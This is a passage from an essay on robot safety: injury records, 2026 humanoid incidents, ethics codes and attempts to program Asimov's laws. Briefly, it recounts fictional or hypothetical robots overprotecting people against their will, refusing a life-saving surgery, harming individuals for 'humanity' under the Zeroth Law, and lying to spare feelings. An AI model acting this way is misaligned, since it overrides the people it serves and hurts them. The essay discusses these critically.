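# Protecting people from robots: why it is common ground in robot ethics and how safety is assured

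## How robots can hurt people and what "safe" means

Robot safety is the branch of engineering that keeps people from coming to harm around machines that move on their own. Writers in robot ethics, a related field of philosophy, disagree about a great deal, including whether a robot could ever deserve moral consideration and whether robots should look after old people. Almost none of them disputes that people need protection from the robots around them. It is harder to say what would justify calling a particular robot safe to live with. Answering that requires an understanding of a few engineering terms and of how robots have injured people.

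A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a program or a learned model to decide what to do, and moves or applies force in the physical world. Welding arms in car factories and self-navigating vacuum cleaners are robots, but chatbots are not. A service robot works outside industrial production and medicine, for example in a shop or a care home. A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, usually with arms and often with two legs.

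Suppose a robot brings a cup of hot tea to an older woman in an armchair. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. The hazards here include the tea, the moving arm, and the weight of the machine if it can topple. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A lid on the cup makes a scald less likely and cooler tea makes it less severe, so either change lowers the risk. A *safety function*, such as the emergency stop, is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

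A *safe state* is the condition a robot goes into when something goes wrong, and the right one depends on the robot. A wheeled robot carrying tea can stop where it is and keep hold of the cup, but if its arm went limp, the tea could spill into someone's lap. A two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power. *Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a robot is acceptably safe in a stated use. The maker's own belief that the robot is safe is not enough, and neither is a year without injuries.

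### Routes to injury

A robot's moving arm can hit a person. How badly it hurts them depends on its speed, the mass behind it and the part of the body it hits, so engineers set limits on contact force. Even a slow robot can trap and crush a person against something solid if its motor keeps pushing. At Tesla's plant in Austin, Texas, a robot built to move aluminium parts pinned a software engineer and dug its metal claws into the engineer's back and arm, according to witness accounts retold in Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026). Someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line, and another worker had to press the emergency stop.

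A heavy robot can also fall on someone. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report by John Keilman, carried by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

A robot arm that is safe when empty may injure someone when it is holding something. The German Aerospace Center tested collisions with a lightweight arm of a kind meant for work beside people. In some tests, the arm held a sharp tool such as a screwdriver, a knife or a needle. The targets included lamb tissue and artificial skin. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when collision detection was off. An arm carrying a cup of tea can also scald someone at a speed at which the bare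 arm would barely bruise them.

Other injuries start with a bad decision, even though every motor and brake works as designed. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids in a care home in 2036 and place the request "Run me a bath—nice and toasty" above the scene. A robot that misjudges "toasty" can scald a frail person without any faulty movement. The tea robot would make the same sort of mistake if it handed the cup to a woman who had dozed off.

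People can also make a robot dangerous by what they do to it or with it. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer shoved a humanoid that had not returned a handshake. Infobae reports that the robot took up a fighting stance and advanced on the customer, kicking and swinging, until two employees held it still. A person can also hijack a connected robot or press the wrong button. Robots can harm people without touching them, too. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* reports that in Macau in March 2026, a woman looked up from her phone, found a humanoid behind her, and felt so unwell that she needed hospital treatment. Police told AFP that the robot had not touched her.

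### The record of deaths and injuries

The first known death caused by a robot came on 25 January 1979, at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. An automated system fetched castings from high storage racks. It was not delivering them properly, so Robert Williams, 25, climbed into the racks to get parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck and killed him. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour (Layne, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, 2023).

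Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research body, and the study is the fullest account of such deaths in the United States. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. That left 41 deaths over 26 years. Thirty-five of the dead were men, and 32 of the deaths happened in manufacturing. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in place. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it made direct contact with the victim. The census lists 25 of the deaths as people getting caught in or compressed by running machinery, and only five as people being struck by an object.

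At least 24 of the 41 died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a similar death in March 2018, just after the period Layne covered. A 63-year-old employee went into a robot cell, adjusted a sensor, and asked the operator to restart the line to see whether the repair had worked. The line ran for two full cycles without trouble. During the third, the employee stepped into the area of one of the robots, which came down on the employee's head.

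The total of 41 is uncertain. NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). The totals probably differ because the researchers used different definitions of a robot. Layne found no clear definition and no injury code specific to robots, and believes that the keyword search missed cases. No newer national total has replaced Layne's, and NIOSH's overview *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, updated October 2026) still cites the study.

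The best American source on nonfatal robot injuries is Ohio's workers' compensation system. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,076 claims that involved a robot. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. About 85% of the claims were for medical care only, with no more than a week off work. One claim was for a death and six were for permanent total disability. Those six made up roughly half of the $8.3 million total cost. This is why risk includes the severity of an injury as well as its likelihood.

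Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they lacked reliable employment figures, so they could not calculate an injury rate. South Korea's figures are similar. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators there between 2009 and 2019, over 95% of them in manufacturing.

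It is unclear how much of this applies in a living room. Most of Layne's cases seem to involve traditional industrial robots, for which the precautions are well understood. People stay outside a fence, and the power is shut off completely before anyone goes in. The woman in the armchair has no fence, and the robot can help her only by coming close while it is running.

### Humanoids in 2026

Humanoids hardly appear in these records because very few existed until recently. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, according to Rachman and colleagues, who cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. To meet the projection, shipments in the last quarter would have to exceed those of the first three combined.

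Even the totals for past humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. According to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics put 2025 humanoid sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000, compared with about 542,000 conventional industrial robots installed in 2024.

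The growing number of robots has led to several accidents in public. In March 2026, a humanoid at a hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, danced so wildly that it knocked things off a table and staff had to restrain it. Employees blamed human error, and one of them had apparently selected the high-energy routine by accident, ABC7 News reported in *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). The same month, at a show in Shaanxi, China, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree spun round with its arms swinging and hit a young boy in the face. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) lists the accident among several falls on stage.

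In July, makers of humanoids told Keilman, in a report carried by Mint, that they knew of no case in which one had seriously hurt or killed anyone. In a September column for Mint, Mala Bhargava describes a later mishap at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, where a humanoid lost its remote connection, fell on its back and thrashed until staff pinned it down to switch it off. On 8 October, during a live stream in Medellín, Colombia, a dancing humanoid hit the host on the back of the head and knocked him over, then smashed a glass display case and fell. The host apparently escaped serious injury, according to *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* (2026).

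The makers' statement may well be true, but it is weak evidence of safety. Whether a company knows about an injury depends partly on whether anyone reports it, and these companies have robots to sell. The bigger problem is that people must have spent little time within reach of working humanoids, though nobody has published a good figure. Over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, data production and research, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts the growth in real-world use that year at just 10%. Robots from the American company Agility do work at a car-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage, so a year of work there would not show whether they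 are safe around people at home.

The robots the public does meet are also often small. Unitree's G1, a common model at shows, weighs 35 kilograms according to Infobae, well under half as much as the heaviest humanoids. Someone usually stands by to grab it.

Rachman and colleagues observe that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Nearly all of those will be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one mistake in 100,000 injures somebody. Ten such robots on trial for a month would make about 30,000 mistakes and most likely injure nobody, but 10,000 of them would injure about ten people every day. A trial without injuries would therefore not show whether the robot was this dangerous or a hundred times safer.

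### Safety as acceptable risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards for robots. It treats a robot as safe if it can operate within limits that reduce the risks to people to an acceptable level, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The limits apply to things that engineers can measure, such as force, speed and distance. A robot that is safe in this sense may still hurt someone, for example by spilling tea on them, a kind of risk people already accept from kettles.

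Calling a risk "acceptable" requires a judgement about whether the benefit is worth it, and to whom, which no measurement can supply. If a robot serves hot tea, someone who cannot get out of her chair unaided might accept a higher risk of being scalded than a visitor who never asked for the robot to come near.

If safety meant only that the robot causes no harm, keeping it switched off would be enough. Zanella and colleagues remark that this would trivially satisfy the standards. But the woman would then have to fetch her own tea, and risk a fall or a scald, or go without. Those harms are real even though no robot causes them. Bhargava makes the related point in Mint that a robot unable to use force cannot carry a suitcase, so the capabilities that make it useful also make its failures worse.

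People can be injured around a robot even when it is switched off. In 202 of the 1,076 Ohio claims, the robot had no power at the time. Suresh and colleagues do not break those claims down by cause, but their data include ordinary trips and strains from lifting robot equipment, both of which can happen with the power off. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot may also make it fall on someone.

Safety also depends on the people around the robot, the job it does and the place where it works. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if a person runs into it while it is standing still and behaving correctly. They also describe a change that ISO made in 2025 to its standard for industrial robot systems. Manufacturers had long sold certain arms as "collaborative robots", and some buyers took the label to mean that the arm was safe in itself. Under the revised standard,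 only an application can count as collaborative, meaning a given robot doing a given job in a given place. At the same speed and with the same cup, the tea robot might be acceptable beside an alert adult but unacceptable with a grandchild crawling on the carpet.

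## Why fiction and scholarship agree that people need protection

The belief that people need protection from robots is older than any working robot. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his long fascination with robots to Isaac Asimov's stories, as Clarke recounts in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). Engineers therefore inherited from fiction both worries about robots and a proposed remedy before there were any robot accidents to study.

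### Rebellion, safeguards and too much protection

Čapek's robots are artificial people made of synthetic living matter, not metal. A company on an island sells them as workers who cost three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. By the end of the play, they have killed every human except Alquist, a builder.

Even before the famous revolt, robots in the play kill people on human orders. Governments have bought them as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens of an occupied territory, apparently at their commander's command. The play therefore shows two dangers, robots that carry out murderous orders and robots that stop taking orders, and perfect obedience would have prevented only the second.

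The company also has safety measures, but they fail because of what people do. Any robot that suffers a violent "attack" must go to the stamping mill for destruction. Helena, the general manager's wife, pities a robot called Radius and gets it spared, although a doctor warns her of the danger. Radius later leads the robots that besiege the house. The managers inside run 1,200 volts through the garden railing. The current kills several robots and then one of the managers, who has gone out with half a billion in banknotes and checks to buy the robots off.

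While they wait, the managers argue about who is to blame. Alquist accuses all of them, including himself, of destroying mankind for profit and progress. Dr. Gall admits that he secretly made some robots more irritable, and Helena says he did it because she asked. The commercial manager blames demand, which led the company to make far too many robots. Only one of them blames the robots, and Alquist contradicts him at once.

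By 1940, when he began to write his own robot stories, Asimov had grown tired of reading about scientists who make robots and are destroyed by them. He called the fear behind these stories the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. The name is a little unfair to Shelley, whose creature turns violent only after its maker abandons it. In a remark that Clarke quotes, Asimov described his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". According to EBSCO's guide to his work, he explained in 1964 that people build safeguards into everything, from stairs to steam engines, and would do the same with robots. In "Runaround" (1942) he set out these safeguards as the Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

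Asimov rejected the idea that robots must turn on their makers. But he compared robots with stairs, which have banisters because people fall, and this implies that he thought a robot without safeguards could do harm.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free. They follow their Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", perfectly. Because almost everything people do carries some danger, the humanoids forbid more and more of it. They replace the police and the bank tellers, watch every human action, and operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. When their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on him too.

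Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* presents the story as part of a dialogue among science fiction writers about one another's work. The Prime Directive looks much like Asimov's clause about harm through inaction, but without any limits. In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson also traced the mood of the story to his first years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib too long.

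Williamson's story shows two meanings of "protection" that are easy to confuse. One is limiting a robot so that it doesn't harm the woman it brings tea to, and the other is having the robot limit what she does to keep her safe from hot tea, steep stairs and late nights. Nearly everyone who writes on robot ethics accepts the first, but the second is much more contested, and an argument for the first doesn't automatically support it.

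These three stories are a small sample but seem to be a fair one. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction about intelligent machines and groups what it finds into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will fulfil their desires but fear that human beings will no longer need one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up against them. Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear.

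Only the last of the four fears involves a machine attacking anyone. In *R.U.R.*, women have stopped having children before the revolt reaches the island, which Dr. Gall attributes to robots having made people superfluous. Robots could have that effect without ever physically hurting anyone.

Čapek and Asimov disagree about whether disaster is likely, but both assume that a machine strong enough to do a person's work is strong enough to hurt that person, and that its makers have to deal with this danger. Stories are poor evidence of what real robots will do, but they show how widely people share these assumptions.

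### How the codes put it

Ethics codes for real robots began partly as replies to Asimov. In 2009 the American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of "responsible robotics", which Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) reprints. The first forbids anyone to deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, as a working system, meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". This law is addressed to the person who deploys the robot, whereas Asimov's First Law was an instruction to the robot.

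A British group did the same a year later, in September 2010, when the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a research funder, helped to bring together roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and people from the arts. The group wrote five principles, which *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints with a commentary. They objected that Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people, when any real law has to bind the humans who design and use robots. Under their third principle, robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security. They add in the commentary that "we will always value human safety over that of machines".

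Later documents widened the range of harms. The British standard BS 8611 (2016), a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates the EPSRC principles and also lists deception, intentional or not, and anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to things) as hazards. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) welcomed both entries. COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, included "do not harm" in its 2017 report on robotics ethics, alongside values such as dignity, autonomy and privacy.

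In July 2026, two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative on humanoids for emotional companionship, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The initiative, which has no legal force, urged companies to practise "technology for good". A few days earlier, the manufacturer UBTech had unveiled a line of lifelike humanoids, which soon received more than 13,000 advance orders. UBTech insisted that the machines were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

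| Code | Who issued it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of responsible robotics, 2009 | Two researchers | No deployment below the highest legal and professional standards |
| EPSRC principles, 2010 | A group convened by British research councils | Design processes that assure safety and security |
| BS 8611, 2016 | The British national standards body | Attention to ethical hazards, including deception |
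| COMEST report, 2017 | A UNESCO advisory commission | "Do not harm", among several other values |
| Companionship initiative, 2026 | Two Chinese industry bodies | "Technology for good" in robots meant for emotional company |

These five sources are not independent. Murphy and Woods and the EPSRC group were both responding to Asimov, and BS 8611 draws on the EPSRC group's work. Alan Winfield, who compiled the Robohub list, was one of the fourteen people who wrote the EPSRC principles. Bryson, another of the fourteen, argues that the AI principles the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 are largely the five EPSRC principles in a slightly different order. The G20, including China, accepted the OECD principles. If Bryson is right, part of the apparent worldwide agreement comes from the meeting that produced the EPSRC principles.

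That meeting also had an economic motive. Bryson recalls that officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, which they saw as a severe threat to the economy. They wanted the press to pay more attention to robot safety and less to people promoting fear. Boden and colleagues openly state the same concern and warn roboticists against ending up like the scientists who work on genetic modification, whose statements to the press, they say, no longer count for anything.

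A commercial motive doesn't make a principle wrong. Companies that want customers to trust their robots have a reason to make the robots trustworthy, but they also have a reason to make them merely look trustworthy, which is often cheaper. The codes are decent evidence of what people in the field will endorse in public, but very weak evidence that anyone is safer.

### Why rival moral theories reach the same answer

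A better reason to take the agreement seriously is that people can reach it from quite different ideas about what makes an action wrong. Suppose that, to save a few dollars, the maker of the tea-carrying robot leaves out a sensor that would stop the arm from pinning someone against a wall.

Someone who thinks morality consists mainly of duties will object that people must not injure others, or risk injuring them, for a trivial gain. Someone who cares only about welfare can compare the harm of a crushed hand with the benefit of a few dollars. Someone who makes consent central will say that it is wrong to impose a risk on people who have not accepted it. The woman in the armchair cannot have accepted a risk that nobody told her about, and her visitors have accepted even less. Writers in the ethics of care would start from her dependence. She needs the robot because she cannot easily get up,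 so she also cannot easily get out of its way, and that increases what others owe her.

All four lines of thought rely on the fact that the maker chose the weight of the arm, the strength of the motor and the software, while the woman can't inspect or change any of them. Boden and colleagues make a related argument that human beings are responsible for a robot's behaviour because robots are tools and somebody decides what they are for. Bryson adds that a manufacturer should answer for a robot exactly as it would for a car or a power tool, and that a robotic car or power tool ought to be safer than an ordinary one.

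The agreement is also easy because the robot doesn't seem to lose anything, which the codes mostly take for granted. Protecting people from a violent man or a dangerous dog means restraining a creature whose own interests also matter. If a robot has no interests, only people can be worse off when it is slowed down, switched off or scrapped.

The theories disagree again when a safety measure has serious drawbacks. A speed limit, for example, might make the robot too slow to catch the woman when she stumbles. A welfare calculation would then have to compare the number of injuries the limit prevents with the number it allows. Many people who believe in duties think injuring someone is worse than failing to prevent an injury, so they may prefer the slow robot even if it leads to more injuries overall. On the consent view, the choice seems to be hers. The care view depends on details the example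 leaves out, such as who else is in the house and how she feels about falling. People with different theories agree about the sensor because it has few drawbacks, unlike a good deal of real safety engineering.

### A principle or only a word?

Everybody is in favour of "safety", perhaps partly because everybody gets to define it. The five codes use the word, or a related one, to cover protection from physical injury, hacking, deception and emotional dependence. Neither Murphy and Woods nor the EPSRC group specifies a maximum force, speed or injury rate. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, found that the five rules overlap and questioned whether they are sufficient.

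The EPSRC discussions suggest that protecting people is more than a slogan, because the group ruled out something that somebody wanted to do. An early draft protected the right of makers and owners to build "self-defence" into a robot, such as an electric shock for thieves and vandals. The group deleted the phrase and concluded that no robot should carry weapons to protect itself. They noted that this went further than the existing law, under which the owner might have had a reasonable excuse.

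Fiction and scholarship agree, roughly, that people who expose others to a dangerous machine have to justify doing so, and that the machine's survival is not a good enough justification. This principle rules out the shock device and the missing sensor, but it doesn't settle whether a robot that scalds one person in ten thousand each year is acceptable.

### Where the agreement comes under strain

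The clearest exception is in the first EPSRC principle, which tells designers not to make robots mainly for killing or hurting people, "except in the interests of national security". Bryson reports that most of those present would have preferred no exception. But armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group became convinced that they would lose influence if they opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. Britain was also a major arms exporter, the sixth largest in the world as of 2014, and Bryson accepts that practical policy has to take this into account.

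Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, attacks the exception on ethical and legal grounds. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since the EPSRC principle is about what a robot is designed to do and Sharkey's title is about who decides to kill. A remotely operated gun on tracks is certainly a robot weapon, but a soldier may still choose every target. Somebody could accept that machine and reject one that picks its own targets, but the wording of the EPSRC exception would cover both.

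Bryson offers a narrower reading of it in a note from 2023: lethal robots in war, perhaps, but never in policing. The argument is that the police may kill only in self-defence, and a robot has no self to defend. It's a neat argument, though it may not be a complete one. Police officers also sometimes kill to save a hostage or a bystander, and a robot could be used for that. In any case the exception means that the agreement doesn't protect everybody. People on the wrong side of a national border fall outside it, much like the citizens of the occupied territory in *R.U.R.*

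Defenders of robot rights seem at first to be more fundamental opponents, since they hold that a robot's interests count for something. David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, argued in *Robot Rights* (2018) that whether robots could and should have rights is a serious question, and that the answer may depend on how people relate to robots as well as on what goes on inside the machine. Bryson takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that because people make and own robots, and owning a person is wrong, nobody should build a robot that is a person. This argument is about what to build, not about denying rights to a person-like robot that already exists.

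Whether or not robots have rights, they don't have permission to hurt people. Human beings have rights, and the police still stop them from hitting each other. Rights for robots might, however, change which safeguards are acceptable. Wiping a robot's memory or destroying it after a single violent incident is prudent if the robot is an appliance, but begins to look like an execution without trial if it is something more. Helena faces this dilemma in Čapek's play when she decides to spare Radius, treating the robot as a being with a claim on her. Her decision is a disastrous mistake in the play, though Čapek could have written Radius as grateful instead.

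A more practical challenge is that some adults would rather take a risk. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, also an EPSRC author, propose an ethical framework for care robots. It gives autonomy priority over other values, including safety, for older people who are mentally capable of making their own decisions. Under this framework, a woman who wants to climb the stairs unaided may do so even if the robot's software rates them as dangerous. Boden and colleagues also concede that the medical benefits of constant monitoring have to be balanced against a person's right to privacy and to refuse treatment.

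This is a strong objection to Williamson's humanoids, and to any real robot that nags or obstructs its owner for the owner's good. It is a much weaker objection to the demand for protection *from* robots. Someone can choose to drink very hot tea, but hardly anyone can choose to accept the risk of a faulty wrist joint in a robot, because hardly anyone could know about it. Owners also can't accept that risk on behalf of a visitor or grandchild. And some of the people most likely to have a care robot have dementia, so on some days it may be unclear whether they can make the decision at all. Sorell and Draper limit their framework to people who are able to make such decisions.

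The last challenge is that keeping robots away from people can itself cause injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 frail people living alone have 100 serious falls a year, and that putting a robot in each home would prevent 20 of those falls but cause 5 serious injuries. Keeping the robots out would then lead to 15 more serious injuries a year. Anyone who counted only the injuries that robots cause would wrongly call this the safe choice.

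The weak point is the figure of 5 serious injuries a year. If the robots caused 25, they would do more harm than good, and a small trial would most likely pass without an injury at either rate. The people harmed might also not be the people who benefit. For instance, the robots might prevent falls among their owners but injure visitors. So the argument from withheld benefits does count against excessive caution, but only someone with good evidence about a particular robot can use it, which gives makers a reason to collect that evidence.

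### What the agreement leaves open

Bruises and burns obviously count as harm, but the codes don't settle what else does. Boden and colleagues also worry about manufacturers telling owners who are attached to a toy robot that it has "needs", which the owners then pay to meet. Bryson's example is an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. Some roboticists reply that a robot has to deceive people a little to relieve loneliness and the depression that comes with it. Bryson thinks this should be tested by experiment and doubts that it's true, given how attached people become to fictional characters without being deceived about them. Asimov had already seen that harm was hard to define. Clarke describes one of his stories, in which a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them and the First Law forbids hurting them.

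They also disagree about whose safety matters. Most refer to humans or users. The draft Montréal Declaration on AI (2017), which Robohub also reprints, refers to the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which would include a dog that a cleaning robot runs over. Taken literally, it would also include a sentient robot, if anyone ever built one, and that would make the debate between Bryson and Gunkel more urgent.

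It is also unsettled how much risk is acceptable and who gets to decide. Boden and colleagues spread responsibility among designers, manufacturers, owners and users, and they give the example of a parent who buys a robot to play with a child and has to supervise. This division covers who should be careful, but not who may decide that one scald in ten thousand is acceptable in return for a year of hot tea. The woman who drinks the tea has a claim to decide, and perhaps so does the daughter who pays for the robot. In practice, the company that sells the same robot to ten thousand other households already decided when it chose how fast the arm would move.

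## Rules of conduct built into the robot

One way to protect people from a robot is to give it rules about how to treat them. Asimov wrote his Three Laws of Robotics for stories, but engineers can also treat them as a design specification and ask what a machine would need to obey them. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

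### What the First Law asks of a machine

To follow just the part of the law about not injuring anyone, the tea robot crossing the carpet with a full cup has to detect every person it could reach, including a grandchild hiding under a blanket. It also has to know that hot tea burns skin and predict where the tea will go if the robot brakes suddenly.

Asimov's words "through inaction" require the robot to do far more. It must predict what will happen to people if it does nothing, so it needs a model of the people and of hazards such as a kettle, stairs or a loose rug. Asimov set no limit on distance or time, so a robot that followed the clause literally would leave the house to look for someone in greater danger, even if it had been asked to make tea.

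The law doesn't mention probability either. Any movement of a heavy arm has some small chance of hurting someone, so a rule without a risk threshold would forbid the robot to move, even though the inaction clause would often require it to.

The two halves of the law can also conflict. Suppose the woman gets up and sways. Grabbing her will quite likely bruise her arm, which is an injury, but if the robot stays still, she may fall, and it will have let her come to harm. Asimov's wording doesn't give either half priority. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, where a robot refuses to perform a life-saving operation because surgery injures the patient. They soften the law to require the robot to minimise harm.

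Minimising harm requires numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a bruise scores 1, a cracked rib 20 and a broken hip 100. Suppose also that a grab causes a bruise half the time and a cracked rib 2% of the time, and that one fall in ten breaks a hip. The expected harm of grabbing her is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.9. If p is the probability that she is really falling, the expected harm of standing still is p × 0.1 × 100, or 10p. Grabbing therefore does less expected harm when p is above 9%. If the programmer scores a broken hip at 50 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 18%, and a robot that estimates a 12% chance of a fall will no longer grab her. The First Law does not specify these scores, so somebody has to choose them.

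Asimov also left it unclear whether a higher law always overrides a lower one. In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy is ordered to collect vital fuel on Mercury, senses danger at the pool, and runs around it in circles. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone in, because orders outrank self-preservation. In The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers explains that the early stories treat the laws as forces of varying strength, so a strong pull from a lower law can balance a weak pull from a higher one. Ranking and weighing need different programs, and an engineer who had only the text of the laws wouldn't know which to write.

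Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which can override the other three. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. Kuipers points out that this could allow a robot to harm a person for humanity's greater good. He finds the same idea in an earlier story, "The Evitable Conflict", in which the machines that run the world's economy interpret the First Law as protecting humanity and not just individuals.

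As a specification, the Zeroth Law is much worse than the First. A robot would have to predict the fate of a whole species, and nobody could check its predictions until far too late. The woman in the armchair would also lose the First Law's valuable assurance that the robot won't hurt her on purpose, because the Zeroth Law allows it to do so if it calculates that humanity would gain.

### Turning harm into something a computer can check

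Sermanet and colleagues quote a more basic objection from roboticists in 2009: the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A few researchers had already tried to translate parts of the First Law into something a computer could check.

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made an early attempt to build in such rules in their 1994 paper "The First Law of Robotics". They worked on planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. An ordinary planner considers only the goal. If told to free up disk space, it may delete somebody's only copy of a research paper. Weld and Etzioni added constraints that ruled out some plans even if they reached the goal. A programmer could list conditions that no step may disturb, and make a second list of conditions that a plan may disturb but must restore before it ends. For the tea robot, "no hot liquid on a person"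 would belong on the first list. "The stair gate is shut" could go on the second, since the robot has to open the gate to get through.

This is a sensible reading of "may not injure", and it doesn't need a theory of ethics. But such a planner protects only what someone has listed, and only if its model of each action's effects is correct. Weld and Etzioni were also writing about software agents that handled files, not machines that could hit anyone. They asked when an agent should stop people from harming themselves, but mostly left the question open.

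Alan Winfield, the Bristol roboticist who helped to write the EPSRC principles, worked on the clause about inaction. He built a "consequence engine", which simulates each action open to the robot, including doing nothing, and compares the results before the robot moves. In trials in 2014, small robots stood in for people and could wander into a "hole" in the arena. When one was heading for the hole, the robot with the consequence engine moved into its path and turned it away. When two were heading there at once, the robot often dithered, and it is usually reported to have saved neither in 14 of 33 trials.

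The likely cause is that nothing tied the robot to its last decision. An engine that keeps comparing every action afresh can switch from one victim to the other whenever its estimates shift slightly, until it is too late to save either. Speedy circles the pool for much the same reason. A programmer could make the robot stick to its first choice, which would probably save one of the two more often, but would have to accept beforehand that the robot will abandon the other.

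Because a consequence engine follows explicit rules, mathematical methods can check its behaviour. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wrote a runnable model of the engine and applied model checking, an exhaustive search through the states that a program can reach. They verified that the model chooses actions that keep people out of harm's way whenever it can. They concede that their rules, which rank individuals first and outcomes second, are too simple for many situations. A home robot, for example, may have to weigh someone's privacy against the need to report a problem. Their method also assumes that someone else has already settled the ethical priorities. The proof covers the robot's choices but not its perception, so a robot that fails to detect a child under a blanket could still step on her.

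A later version of the engine controlled one of a pair of Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had the other robot, which had no such engine, play a human who walks to one of two spots on the floor, which stand for buttons. The correct button brings a reward and the other a penalty. The assistant robot knows which is correct, but the "human" doesn't. About once a second, the assistant's software goes through three steps:

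1. It generates five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left one, or point to the right one.
2. It predicts where both robots would end up after each action. It takes the human to be heading for whichever button lies closest to the human's direction of travel, and it assumes that the human will obey if the assistant points.
3. It scores each predicted outcome and carries out the best one, provided that the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

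The score is q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the distance between the human's final position and the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 if the human ends up on the wrong button (d = 0) and 0.92 if the human ends up half a metre away. When the human sets off towards the wrong button, doing nothing therefore scores badly and pointing to the correct one scores well, so the assistant waves its arms to redirect the human. It does not intervene when the human is already going the right way.

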